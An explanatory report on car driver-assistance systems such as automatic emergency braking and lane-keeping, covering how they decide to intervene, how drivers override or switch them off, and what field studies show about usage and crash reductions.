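# When cars overrule their drivers: evidence on accepting, overriding and switching off safety interventions

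## How driver-assistance systems intervene and how drivers refuse them

Driver-assistance systems use cameras, radar and other sensors to help people drive. Many only inform or warn. Others act on the car without a command from the driver: they brake, steer, limit its speed or keep the engine from starting. Such an action is an intervention, and drivers do not always want it.

A driver travelling at 54 km/h on a two-lane street may come up behind a delivery van that has stopped to unload and, with the opposite lane empty, plan to steer around it. Before the driver starts to steer, the car brakes sharply. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which applies the brakes when it detects an imminent collision, has worked as its engineers intended, because the car was heading straight at the van. To the driver, who was about to steer clear, the braking is still a mistake. The driver may press the accelerator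 to cancel it, or later look for a way to switch AEB off.

### From sensor data to braking

An intervention starts with detection. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), made automatic emergency braking (AEB) compulsory on new cars from September 2029. Its rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, describes sensors that detect objects ahead of the car and provide each object's distance and speed.

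Distance and speed describe only the present, so the software has to predict the vehicles' paths to anticipate a collision. The most common assumption, according to *Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle* (Kovaceva, Murgovski and colleagues, 2023), is that the vehicle in front will hold its speed and its position across the road. A simple calculation extends the car's own course in the same way. Neither assumption accounts for what a driver intends to do. Toyota argued to the regulator that no design can predict the intentions of the driver in front, and the same limit applies to the car's own driver. In the example, only the driver knew of the plan to swing out.

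The software uses the predicted paths to compute a time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. If the van is stopped 30 metres ahead and the car approaches at 54 km/h (15 metres per second), the time to collision is 2 seconds. If the van were moving in the same direction at 36 km/h, the closing speed would be 5 metres per second and the time to collision would be 6 seconds.

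The time to collision at which a car must start braking depends on its closing speed. A car that closes at speed *v* and brakes at a steady rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to lose its closing speed, so it must start when the time to collision is *v*/2*a*. At 15 m/s and a braking rate of 5 m/s², that is 1.5 seconds before impact. Moving sideways by a distance *d* at a steady sideways acceleration *s* takes √(2*d*/*s*), whatever the forward speed. Two metres at a gentle 3 m/s² takes about 1.2 seconds. Between 1.5 and 1.2 seconds before impact, then, it is too late to avoid a collision by moderate braking, but the driver can still steer around the obstacle easily. The opening event falls in that interval, which widens with speed. At 108 km/h (30 m/s), braking must start 3 seconds before impact, while steering can still start as late as 1.2 seconds before.

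(The sum is a simplification, since neither brakes nor steering reach full effect at once. The model that Kovaceva and colleagues use lets both build up at a limited rate. It also warns that a crude description of how the car handles can put the intervention too early or too late, even when the sensors have made no error.)

Engineers have several ways to decide when a system should intervene. The simplest is to set a fixed time to collision. Another is to intervene just before a crash becomes unavoidable. Kovaceva and colleagues develop a third, based on the edge of the driver's comfort zone, so the system does not intervene while the driver could still avoid the crash by braking or steering comfortably. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a method that lists the steering, braking and accelerating manoeuvres that could still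 avoid a crash, and brakes only when none remain.

Any of the methods that wait longer before intervening could have spared the driver in the example, but waiting also adds risk. If the driver had been looking at a phone, and the car had waited until 1.2 seconds before impact and then braked at 5 m/s², it would have hit the van at about 24 km/h. Full braking from that point on a dry road would still have stopped it. Regulators have accepted some of this risk. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 98/01* (2021) reproduces UN Regulation 152, the international rule for AEB in cars, and allows a passenger car approaching a stationary one at the speed in the example to hit it at up to 30 km/h.

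Braking is normally the last stage of a sequence that begins with a forward collision warning (FCW). The warning has to come early because drivers react slowly. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches to an Emergency Obstacle* (2021) gives a figure of about 0.7 seconds for a human driver to sense a braking event and respond, against 0.17 seconds for an automatic system to sense one. The 2021 text of Regulation 152 requires the warning at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking towards another car, if the system can anticipate the collision that early. In the example, that puts the warning 2.3 seconds before impact. The warning must also take at least two forms out of sound, light and vibration.

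If the driver does not respond, some systems first brake lightly, which slows the car slightly and warns the driver again. Emergency braking follows. The regulation requires the system to demand a deceleration of at least 5 m/s², a little over half of what good tyres can deliver on a dry road. If the driver is already braking but too gently, the system adds force. It may release the brakes if the danger passes.

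Lane systems use a camera to find the lane markings, then estimate when the car will cross the line by dividing its distance from the line by the speed of its sideways drift. A car 0.4 metres from the line and drifting at 0.5 metres per second will cross it in 0.8 seconds. Lane departure warning (LDW) then alerts the driver. Lane departure prevention (LDP) also steers slightly, or brakes the wheels on one side, to bring the car back. Neither system acts while the turn signal is on, because the signal shows that the driver means to change lanes. *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, notes that drivers commonly change lanes without signalling. They then get an alert for a manoeuvre they meant to make.

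### The ladder of interventions

How much a refusal costs the driver depends on how strongly the system acts. The usual designs form a ladder.

| Rung | Example | What a driver must do to carry on regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The current speed limit on the instrument panel | Nothing |
| Warning | A beep, a flashing symbol, a vibrating steering wheel | Ignore it |
| Resistance | An accelerator pedal that stiffens at the speed limit | Push harder |
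| Overridable action | AEB, or steering back into the lane | Press the accelerator firmly, or hold the wheel |
| Action without override | An ignition lock after a failed breath test | No control in the car will do it |

Researchers call the bottom row hard protection, and they call designs that push back but yield to a determined driver soft protection. One product can take several of these forms. Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) compares the car's speed with the limit it reads from signs or a map, and it exists as a display, a warning, a stiff pedal and a limiter. European rules allow a version that starts with a visual alert and adds sound only if the driver does not slow down.

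The higher a system sits on the ladder, the more damage a wrong action can do. A needless beep takes some of the driver's attention, while needless hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. A system's place on the ladder doesn't depend on how often it acts. A lane warning that sounds ten times on the way to work sits low, but it may annoy drivers more than automatic braking that activates once in three years.

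### Four outcomes, and a fifth that does not fit

A hazard either exists or does not, and the system either acts or does not, which gives four possible outcomes. Acting on a real hazard is a correct intervention, and acting when no hazard exists is a false positive. Failing to act on a real hazard is a missed hazard, or false negative. Doing nothing when no hazard exists is correct inaction, which makes up nearly all driving and goes unreported.

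The braking for the van does not fit neatly into this scheme. The obstacle was real, so the braking was not a false positive, and it formally counts as a correct intervention because a crash would have followed if the driver had done nothing. But an intervention is unnecessary when it responds to a real object or event that the driver already has under control, as this driver did. Unnecessary interventions differ from false positives in cause and remedy. Braking for a shadow or an overhead sign is a detection failure, which better sensors can reduce. Even perfect sensors would still have detected the van, and the car would have had no information about what the driver was going to do next.

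Interventions for obstacles that weren't there are also easier to count than interventions the driver didn't need. An engineer can usually tell from the recorded camera images whether an obstacle was there. It is harder to establish whether the driver would have steered in time, because the car intervened first. The driver's own confidence is weak evidence, since drivers who crash were often confident too. Pedestrians raise the same difficulty. Volkswagen argued to the US regulator that pedestrians may change course and avoid the collision themselves, so a car that brakes early for them may have braked unnecessarily.

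Official definitions do not always separate braking for no obstacle from unnecessary braking for a real one. Answering petitions against its AEB rule, NHTSA (2024) defined false positives as braking when no crash is imminent, such as when there is no true obstacle. Read literally, that definition also includes some braking for real objects. Under Regulation 152, the test is the driver's perception, and systems should avoid emergency braking "where the driver would not recognise an impending collision". Drivers use "phantom braking" for sudden braking with no obstacle ahead, which can refer to AEB or to another system such as adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. Figures collected under these different definitions do not count the same events.

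### Why one error trades for the other

Every system of this kind has an intervention threshold, the estimated probability of harm above which it acts. Some methods compute this probability directly, such as Eidehall and Petersson's, which samples many random ways the traffic scene might develop. Others use time to collision as a stand-in. A car that acts at 3 seconds has a lower probability threshold than one that acts at 1 second, because a much smaller share of the situations it acts on would otherwise end in a crash.

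If engineers set the example car to brake 3 seconds before reaching the van, it would brake early enough for almost every inattentive driver. It would also brake for drivers who habitually slow down late and for anyone about to pull out and overtake, because at that point an attentive driver and a distracted one can produce identical sensor readings. The readings differ only when the car is closer and the attentive driver turns the wheel. Waiting for that difference avoids braking unnecessarily for the attentive driver, but it uses up the distance the car needs to stop for the distracted one.

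The same adjustment that removes unwanted braking also adds missed or late interventions. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches to an Emergency Obstacle* reports that too high a time-to-collision setting makes AEB hypersensitive and prone to false positives. *Performance Analysis of C-V2I-based Automotive Collision Avoidance* (2018), which studies collision alerts sent to cars over a mobile network, finds that a strict setting drastically cuts needless alerts but leaves some collisions undetected or detected too late. It also notes that too many warnings can teach drivers to disregard the next one, so a sensitive setting may lose some of the safety it was meant to add. Better sensors and prediction can reduce both errors at once, whereas moving the threshold reduces one at the expense of the other. Where the threshold should sit depends on how serious each error is, and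 there is a formula for calculating it.

### Ways of refusing, and what each leaves on record

A driver who disagrees while the brakes are on can override them. Under Regulation 152, any positive action that shows awareness of the emergency can count as an override, such as pushing the accelerator to the floor or operating the turn signal, so a driver who had signalled before pulling out around the van might never have felt the brakes. Logs and experiments can show precisely when a driver overrode the system, but not whether the driver or the car was right, because a driver with a clear road and one who has not noticed the cyclist can press the accelerator in the same way. The lack of an override is also weak evidence that the driver agreed, since a short burst of braking can be over before a driver has had the 0.7 seconds needed to respond.

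Deactivation means switching a system off in advance, either for one trip or permanently. Researchers often measure its opposite, the activation rate, which is the share of equipped vehicles in which they find the system on. Cox and colleagues had trained observers read the settings of cars that customers had brought to dealerships around Washington, DC, for service. The strength of this method is that it records behaviour rather than opinion, but it captured only one moment in one prosperous, largely urban region. The driver's age and sex came from insurance records, and the insured person may not have been the one who last drove the car. Observers could study only systems that keep their last setting, which excluded most newer AEB, because it either switches itself back on at every start or has no off switch. Some Mazdas have a button that disables several systems for a single trip, and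 observers could not distinguish a driver who presses it every morning from one who never does. A system may also be on only because nobody changed the factory setting.

Many lane-assistance systems let the driver turn off the steering but keep the warning. A study may count such a system as "on" even though the driver has refused the steering intervention.

Trip records from cars track drivers over time. Volkswagen submitted such records from Europe to argue that American drivers should be able to switch off automatic emergency braking (AEB). NHTSA replied that roads and driving habits differ too much for the data to apply. Also, under Regulation 152, drivers must switch AEB off again after every start, in at least two deliberate steps, so a low number of deactivations may reflect the effort required as well as satisfaction with the system.

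In September 2025 a French delegate told a UN working party on vehicle rules that France's market surveillance authority had received hundreds of reports of unwanted braking. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025), the carmakers' association OICA replied that pressing the accelerator was one way to suppress it. This does not fully address the complaints, because drivers can only override braking after it has begun, and they were objecting that the car braked at all.

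Complaint files are useful for showing that a fault exists and sometimes which model has it. They cannot give a rate, because they leave out drivers who didn't complain and kilometres driven without incident, and publicity can increase complaints even if the cars haven't changed. They also overlap with the other records. The Connexion's *Drivers in France bring legal case over ‘phantom braking’* quotes a woman who switches off her emergency braking every time she uses the car and has also joined a collective legal action. She would appear in both a deactivation log and a complaint count. The Facebook group for affected drivers had around 3,000 members, but that figure doesn't measure how many braking events occurred.

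Finally, a buyer can refuse a system by not paying for it. Sales figures for optional equipment reflect that choice, but they also reflect the price and whatever else the dealer put in the package. Buyers in the United States can now rarely refuse AEB this way, because it is standard on virtually every new car sold there.

Surveys reach people whom none of these records cover, including those who dislike a system but put up with it. They also collect people's reasons, which system settings don't show. But the answers depend on memory and on what people are willing to admit. Some surveys also ask about equipment the respondents have never had, so respondents have to predict, for example, whether they would tolerate a speed alert or turn it off.

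## Lane-keeping systems that drivers switched off, then left on

American drivers have switched off lane systems more than any other equipment that helps them avoid crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has sent observers to dealership service bays three times since 2015 to check the settings of customers' cars. Over eight years, the share of cars with their lane system on rose from about a third to 87%. Some of that rise comes from which cars the observers saw, and some may be because off switches are now harder to reach.

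### Three rounds of observations

The 2015 round covered only Hondas. IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017) reports that about a third had lane departure warning (LDW) on, while all but one had forward collision warning (FCW) on. *EDR Reported Driver Usage of Crash Avoidance Systems for Honda Vehicles*, by Wiacek, Firey and Mynatt, cites a count of 184 cars for this round, but the published count was 265, with LDW on in 87.

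In 2016 the institute widened the survey to nine manufacturers, and 51% of 983 vehicles had a lane system on. *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2018) reports much higher rates for other equipment, with front crash prevention on in 93% of the cars that had it and blind-spot monitoring on in 99%. The study also matched owners' survey answers to their cars' settings, and owners who had the lane system off were more likely to call its warnings distracting and unnecessary.

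Two sets of electronic records support a figure of about half for those years. Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues (2016), in *Large-Scale Field Test of Forward Collision Alert and Lane Departure Warning*, collected data over the air for about a year from 1,958 owners of 2013 General Motors cars in 48 states. LDW was on for 50% of driving time and FCW for 91%. Wiacek and colleagues read the crash recorders of 150 newer Hondas that needed towing after crashes between 2017 and 2021. The lane system was on in 73 of them, and FCW with automatic emergency braking (AEB) was on in 149. The sample omits drivers whom the lane system prevented from crashing, so it slightly understates use.

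For the 2023 round, Cox and colleagues sent observers to ten dealerships of the six makers that had accepted the institute's invitation. They excluded cars with fewer than 100 miles on the odometer because the owners had barely had time to choose a setting. Of the remaining 2,384 cars, 2,068 (87%) had a lane system switched on.

| Maker | Cars | Warning or steering on | Steering on, where fitted | Main form of warning | Off switch |
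|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazda | 718 | 99% | 97% | Driver chooses vibration or sound | Button or menu |
| Volvo | 724 | 93% | 89% | Vibration | Button or menu |
| Ford | 325 | 78% | 35% | Vibration | Button |
| Honda | 374 | 75% | 56% | Vibration, then sound | Button or menu |
| Hyundai | 202 | 63% | 58% | Sound | Button |
| Kia | 41 | 56% | 46% | Sound | Button |

Because the rates vary so widely, the overall average depends on the mix of cars. Observers spent eight weeks each on Mazda and Volvo but only two or four on every other brand, so the two makers with the highest rates supplied 60% of the sample. Weighting each maker equally lowers the average to 77%, and the combined rate for the other four makers is about 73%. Both figures are still far above 51%.

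The 87% includes cars with only the warning on. Of the cars that had both functions, 76% had the steering function on and 11% had only the warning on. More than three quarters of the Fords had some part of the system on, but only about a third had the steering function on.

Even so, the rise appears within individual manufacturers. Four manufacturers were included in both the 2016 and 2023 rounds, and use of lane departure prevention (LDP) went up at Ford, Honda and Volvo. Mazda stayed near 100%, but the 2016 sample contained only two Mazdas with LDP. Honda has the longest series, with use at 33% in 2015, 49% among the crashed cars of 2017 to 2021, and 75% in 2023. The changes between these figures are approximate, because the equipment changed over that time and the crashed cars came from all over the country.

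All ten dealerships were in the prosperous area around Washington, DC. This may not matter much for the mid-2010s, since General Motors data from 48 states came within two percentage points of the 2016 dealership observations. But the 87% figure comes from the Washington area alone.

### Why more drivers leave them on

More lane-keeping systems steered as well as warned in 2023 than in 2016, more vibrated instead of beeping, and more had the off switch in a menu. Some may also have worked better. Because these changes happened together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed to drivers leaving the systems on.

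Automatic steering spread fastest, from 44% of the cars observed in 2016 to 99% of those observed in 2023. Cox and colleagues estimated that cars with lane departure prevention (LDP) were 54% more likely to have the lane system on than cars with only a warning (95% confidence interval 14% to 66%). Their regression controlled for the maker, the car's age and mileage, the type of off switch, and the age and sex of the insured driver.

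That estimate is based on very little data. Only 22 of the 2,384 cars had a system that warned the driver but could not steer. Twelve were Mazdas, all with the system on, and ten were Hyundais, of which one had it on. Among Hyundais with systems that could steer, two thirds had them on. Nearly every Mazda had its system on, whatever the type, so the comparison depends almost entirely on the ten Hyundais with only a warning.

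The 2016 round is a better test because both types were common then. Cars with LDP were 35% more likely to have the system on, which implies rates of roughly 44% for warning-only cars and 60% for cars that could steer. If every car in 2016 had been able to steer, the overall rate would have been about 60% instead of 51%. Steering alone would account for about a quarter of the rise to 87%.

The Ford figures also make it doubtful that drivers simply prefer steering to warnings. Ford lets drivers choose either or both, and 42% of the cars were set to warn without steering, a larger share than had steering turned on. But a factory setting could produce the same pattern.

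The evidence for the change from sound to vibration is better. In the General Motors study, the Chevrolet Equinox could only beep, while two Cadillac models let the driver choose between beeps and a vibrating seat. Cadillac owners chose the vibrating seat for about 90% of their driving. Lane departure warning was on for 64% of driving time with the vibrating seat and 32% with beeps.

Much of that difference could come from differences between Cadillac and Chevrolet owners. Flannagan and colleagues partly separated the effects of brand and alert type in a statistical model. Driving a Cadillac roughly halved the odds that LDW was off, and mainly using the vibrating seat roughly halved them again. But drivers had picked their own alerts, and those who stayed with beeps may have differed in other ways. In the 2016 observations, which covered more makers, the gap was smaller, at 54% for vibrating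 warnings and 46% for audible ones. Changing every audible warning to a vibrating one would have added about eight points at most.

The form of the alert matters so much because lane warnings are frequent. With LDW on, the typical General Motors car gave 37 lane alerts per 100 miles, compared with about one warning of an imminent collision. At first, only about a fifth of the lane alerts came from lane changes without a signal. In most of the others, the car had touched or crossed a line without changing lanes. Those alerts were accurate, but drivers usually have the car under control when this happens.

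Many owners tried LDW and then switched it off. Over the first 10,850 miles, the share of trips with LDW off rose from 38% to 78% in the Equinox, and from 20% to 38% and 32% to 40% in the two Cadillacs. The drivers whom the system would have warned most were among the most likely to switch it off. The cars kept recording alerts silently when LDW was off, and drivers who had it off triggered more of them, about 48 per 100 miles. Equinox drivers who spent more time over the right-hand line were also more likely to have LDW off.

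The 2023 cars do not show drivers losing patience in the same way. Their average mileage was about 31,000, nearly three times the distance over which the General Motors owners had made up their minds. Each additional 10,000 miles lowered the likelihood that the lane system was on by only 2%. This is some of the better evidence that drivers now object less to the systems themselves, but it is not proof, because each car was checked only once.

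How well a system keeps the car in its lane may also affect whether drivers leave it on. IIHS's *Challenge accepted* (2018) describes road tests of a Volvo S90, a Chevrolet Malibu, a Honda Accord and a Ford Fusion. A test driver let each car drift towards the lane markings at 50 mph, 40 times on curves and 40 times on straight road. On roads with solid markings, the Volvo never crossed the inside edge of the line by more than 35 centimetres, and the Malibu stayed within that distance in 80% of trials. The Accord and the Fusion did so in fewer than 20%. Earlier observations had found that Volvo and General Motors owners used their systems more than Ford and Honda owners did.

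The two more successful cars also began to steer earlier and turned less sharply. With emergency braking, acting earlier usually means more interventions that the driver did not need. Earlier steering can at least be gentler, so drivers may hardly notice it. Four cars are too few to establish the cause. Any other difference between these makers, including where they put the off switch, could explain the pattern equally well.

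### A menu or a button

In 2023, the lane system was on in 93% of cars that had its setting in a menu, compared with 81% of those with a button. In a regression that adjusted for the maker and other differences, cars with the menu setting were 15% more likely to have the system on (confidence interval 10% to 19%).

That number also comes from fewer comparisons than the sample size suggests. Ford, Hyundai and Kia mainly used buttons, so their cars provide little data on menus, and Mazda's rates were close to 100% with either design. Most of the information therefore comes from Honda and Volvo. Honda's menus were in some of its newer models, which may differ from the older ones in more than the switch.

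Together, these effects can explain much of the rise. If steering, vibration and menus each had the effect that the two IIHS rounds suggest, and the effects multiply, the 2016 rate of 51% would rise to about 74%. That is close to the 2023 rate of 77%, which counts each maker equally. The 74% is a generous estimate, because some cars in 2016 already warned by vibration. In IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024), Aimee Cox credits both better designs and growing acceptance of crash avoidance systems, and calls the new designs "a little harder to turn off and a lot less annoying".

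Making drivers use a menu instead of a button to switch off a lane-keeping system can raise the activation rate without making anyone like the system more. A mildly annoyed driver will press a button but may not work through several screens, so the rate for cars with menus includes both drivers who are content with the system and drivers who didn't bother to switch it off. The lane system in Volvo's XC90 took several menu steps to switch off, and it was on in 86% of the XC90s observed in 2016. That figure doesn't show how many owners would have switched it off if they had had a button.

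IIHS noted that drivers could turn off most of the lane systems with one press, which was not true of front crash prevention. The 2016 difference between lane systems (51%) and front crash prevention (93%) may therefore reflect how easy the systems were to switch off as well as what drivers thought of them.

Mazda's cars are the clearest case of acceptance. In 452 of them with LDP, one press of a button would have turned the system off and kept it off at the next start, but only 1% had it off. Hyundai and Kia cars also had buttons, and the lane system was off in 37% and 44% of them, respectively. An easy switch clearly does not make drivers use it, and when almost nobody does, most must be content with the system or at least indifferent to it.

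Excluding the other 254 Mazdas with LDP, which had the single-trip button, lowers the overall rate only from 87% to 85%, so these cars do not account for the rise.

Acceptance is even harder to measure when a system switches back on at every start. European rules require this of speed assistance, and Cox and colleagues suggest it to American carmakers as a way to increase use. An observer who starts such a car at a dealership will always find the system on. To learn how drivers react, researchers would have to count how often drivers switch it off during a trip.

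### Braking and speed warnings in the same cars

The 2023 observers also recorded AEB settings, but only on the 293 cars that let drivers change them and saved the change. AEB was on in 93% of these cars, and at least the collision warning was on in 96%. This is a narrow group, and a third of it was Ford F-150 pickups, which let drivers turn AEB off because owners may fit a plough to the front bumper. AEB was off in 14% of the F-150s. In the Hyundais and Kias, a few drivers had kept the warning on but switched off the braking.

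Speed warnings were more common. Of 1,214 cars that could show a warning when the driver exceeded the speed limit, 70% had it on (71% in the version Cox and colleagues published in 2025). Another 14% displayed the limit without a warning, and 16% had the system off. Of the 763 cars that could also sound an alert, only 14% had the sound on.

The low figure for sound may reflect factory settings as well as a dislike of beeps. According to its owner's manual, the 2017 Mazda CX-5 has the display on and the warning off by default. Of the Mazdas observed, 77% had those settings and only 2% had the sound on. Of the 19 Hyundais and Kias with the option, 16 had it on. In an earlier IIHS survey, over 60% of drivers said they would keep an audible speed alert on if their car had one. The 14% figure does not really contradict that survey, because many of the owners observed in 2023 may never have opened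 the settings menu.

Drivers who used the sound tended to set the warning to start further above the speed limit. About 70% of those with only a visual warning had it set to appear as soon as they passed the limit, compared with 53% of those with sound. Drivers with sound were also more likely to choose a margin of 10 mph or more.

Drivers also report high use of a related system, a camera that watches for distraction and drowsiness. In IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* (2025), nearly nine in ten surveyed owners of cars with the camera said they used it most or all of the time. Nobody checked these answers against the cars' settings.

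### What lane systems do for crashes

Studies of crash records usually establish only whether a car had a lane-keeping system when it left the factory, so they should underestimate the benefit of having it on if many drivers switch it off. If half the owners have switched it off, and those owners otherwise crash as often as the rest, a system that prevents 20% of relevant crashes when on will appear to prevent 10%.

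IIHS's *Lane departure warning, blind spot detection help drivers avoid trouble* (2017) used this reasoning to explain a modest result. Cars with LDW had 11% fewer single-vehicle, sideswipe and head-on crashes than similar cars without it, and 21% fewer such crashes with injuries. A Swedish study of Volvos had found a 53% reduction in relevant injury crashes. If between a third and a half of the American drivers had LDW on, a 21% reduction across all equipped cars would mean a 42% to 63% reduction among those who used it, a range that includes the Swedish figure.

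Newer evidence makes this explanation less convincing. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), by PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US government, linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police reports from 16 states. It compared each group's relevant crashes with crashes used to measure how much the cars were on the road. For lane systems, it examined only crashes in which a single vehicle left the road.

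Cars with lane departure warning (LDW) alone had 2% fewer of these crashes, which could be due to chance. Cars that also had steering intervention had 5.3% fewer of these crashes overall and 9.2% fewer with moderate or worse injuries. For cars that also had lane centring, which steers continuously to hold the middle of the lane, the reductions were 4.4% and 10.6%. Only this last group had a statistically significant reduction in fatal and serious crashes, about 12%. Steering plausibly prevents more crashes than a warning alone, but this is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap.

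AEB cut front-to-rear crashes by 49% in the same data, compared with the 5.3% reduction measured for lane steering. Disuse cannot account for a gap that large, because even if only half the drivers had kept lane steering on, the reduction for those who used it would be about 11%.

If switching off had been the main problem, the benefit should also have grown as more drivers left the systems on. PARTS found no significant change in the benefit between cars of model years 2015 to 2019 and 2020 to 2023. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement, and a car's model year is only a rough guide to whether its driver keeps the system on. Still, the data provide little evidence that higher use has already prevented many more crashes.

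Insurance records also give little evidence that adding steering helps. Consumer Reports describes an analysis of claims for BMWs from 2013 to 2017, in which a package of FCW, LDW and AEB reduced claims for injuries to others by 16%, but adding lane keeping did not reduce them further. Claims data do not distinguish types of crash, so minor collisions could mask a small effect on cars leaving the road. In the magazine's survey, 74% of owners were satisfied with lane keeping and 81% with AEB. Only 35% said that lane keeping had helped them avoid a crash, compared with 54% for AEB. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) reported growing benefits as Mazda combined and updated its systems, but results for a bundle of features do not show how much the lane system contributed.

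Lane systems have limits even when drivers leave them on. The cameras must detect the lane markings, and in the typical General Motors car LDW was available for only about 80% of the driving above its minimum speed. IIHS researchers examined 631 crashes in which a vehicle had drifted out of its lane and found that 34% of the drivers were physically incapacitated, many of them asleep or ill. A warning is of little use to such a driver, and after a system steers the car back once, there is still nobody in control.

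## Automatic emergency braking in everyday driving

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) acts on a car more forcefully than a lane system does, yet fewer drivers switch it off. For *Field Study of Light-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems*, Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues (2018) recorded a year of driving in 1,021 Cadillacs from model year 2015. Owners could turn the automatic braking off in a menu, and the car would save that setting, but they left it fully on for 96% of driving time. One likely reason is that it rarely intervened. In nearly 12 million miles, the cars braked on their own or added force to the driver's braking about once every 10,000 miles, and 44% of the cars never did either during the study.

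### How many crashes AEB prevents

AEB roughly halves the number of times cars run into the vehicle ahead. The largest analysis, by PARTS, used the same equipment records and police reports that showed only small benefits from lane systems. Cars with AEB had 49.1% fewer front-to-rear crashes as the striking vehicle (95% confidence interval 48.5% to 49.7%). The reduction was 55.3% for crashes with moderate or worse injuries and 41.8% for those with serious or fatal injuries.

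To allow for differences in how much the cars were driven, PARTS compared these crashes with those in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, which the car's own AEB is not designed to prevent. Suppose cars without AEB hit the vehicle ahead 100 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind. If cars with AEB hit the vehicle ahead only 51 times for every 100, the reduction is 49%. The analysis also adjusted for the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit and other conditions.

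This method would exaggerate the benefit if AEB caused collisions from behind, for example by braking hard for no reason. MITRE (2025), the non-profit that runs the partnership's analyses, checked for this using mileage. Cars with AEB were hit from behind no more often per mile than cars without it, and possibly less often. On *PARTS*, its page about the partnership, the regulator NHTSA reports a 50% reduction in crashes using mileage and telematics, compared with 48% using the crash-based method.

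The mileage check is also some of the best evidence on the harm from unwanted braking. If unwanted braking often led to rear-end collisions, cars with AEB should have had more of them than cars without it. But a serious fault in one model may not show up in an average over many.

A weaker comparison shows why the choice of control group matters. Flannagan and colleagues also examined crashes severe enough for the car to report them automatically, in about 52,000 General Motors cars with AEB and 173,000 without any forward collision system. The cars with AEB had 11% fewer frontal crashes per mile. Only about a quarter of frontal crashes are of a type that AEB can address, so they calculated that the reduction in those could be 45%. But the same figures imply that the cars with AEB also had 24% fewer side, rear and other non-frontal crashes, which AEB does not address. The owners of the two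 groups of cars probably drove differently, so the match with the PARTS result may be a coincidence.

Most recent American cars have AEB because their makers promised to fit it. In 2016, IIHS and NHTSA brokered a voluntary commitment by 20 carmakers to equip at least 95% of their vehicles. The deadline was 2023 for vehicles rated at up to 8,500 pounds and 2026 for those up to 10,000 pounds. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reported that Stellantis had completed the last part of the commitment. The federal standard has yet to take effect, and NHTSA now wants to delay it until 2031.

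The commitment required only modest braking. A system qualified if, in tests at 12 and 25 mph, it slowed the car by 10 mph in one or by 5 mph in both. A car could therefore qualify and still hit the target at 15 mph in the 25 mph test. Many systems now do much better, and PARTS found that the crash reduction grew from 45.5% for model years 2015 to 2017 to 51.6% for 2021 to 2023. AEB's effect has also become harder to measure, because few new cars without it remain for comparison. PARTS had to adjust its estimates for cars from 2020 onwards because new cars tend to crash less regardless of their equipment.

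The benefit for people outside vehicles is much smaller. Cars with pedestrian AEB had 8.5% fewer frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people not in a motor vehicle. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* had earlier reported a similar 9%. PARTS estimated a 10% reduction for fatal and serious injuries, but the data were too sparse to establish a benefit. These figures include only crashes with at least a possible injury, because police reports contain few pedestrian crashes without one. A crash still counts if AEB slowed the car enough to cause a bruise instead of a broken leg, so the 8.5% figure does not reflect such reductions in severity.

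Newer systems may protect pedestrians better than these crash records suggest. In night-time track tests by the American motoring organisation AAA, cars avoided none of the pedestrian impacts in 2019 and 60% in 2025. Results varied widely between models, according to AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). High-visibility clothing improved some cars' night-time performance but prevented others from detecting the pedestrian.

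### How often vehicles brake, and how often they need to

Two large studies of trucks add to the Cadillac data. *Field Study of Heavy-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems* (Grove, Atwood and colleagues, 2016) used video of the road and the driver in 150 American trucks. *An investigation of truck drivers' behaviour before and during real-world advanced emergency braking* (Schindler, Bianchi Piccinini and Decoster, 2025) used electronic records, without video, from Volvo and Renault trucks in France and Germany.

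| Study | Distance | Activations | Rate per 10,000 miles | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flannagan and colleagues, 1,021 cars | 11.9 million miles | 1,237, of which 979 included automatic braking | 1.04, or 0.82 with automatic braking | None, as there was no video |
| Grove and colleagues, 150 trucks | 3.2 million miles | 264 | About 0.8 | 34% needed, 62% unnecessary, 3% false |
| Schindler and colleagues, a large truck fleet | Not published | Tens of thousands | Not published | None |

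The other 258 Cadillac activations came from brake assist, which adds force when the driver presses the brake pedal quickly in an emergency.

Most activations in the Cadillacs were slight. More than half occurred at 10 mph or less, and many of the others lasted no longer than 0.08 seconds. That left 370 longer activations at higher speeds. In these events, automatic braking without brake assist lasted an average of 0.34 seconds and slowed the car by less than 1 mph. The driver may have noticed only the accompanying collision warning. In ten events, the car braked automatically and brake assist also boosted the driver's emergency braking, slowing the car by an average of 16 mph.

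Grove and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether the braking was justified. Reviewers watched video of every AEB activation and judged whether the driver had needed to act to avoid a crash. If not, they checked whether the radar had detected a real object in the truck's path. Grove and colleagues call braking for such an object "advisory", which is close to an unnecessary intervention. About 91 of the 264 activations were needed, 164 were unnecessary and 9 were false.

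The shares of unnecessary and false activations differed sharply between the two makers in the study. One maker's trucks had 234 activations, of which 68% were unnecessary and one was false. The other's had 30, of which 13% were unnecessary and 27% were false, although with so few events the true share of false activations could be anywhere from 14% to 44%. The makers may have set different intervention thresholds, but their trucks also drove different routes.

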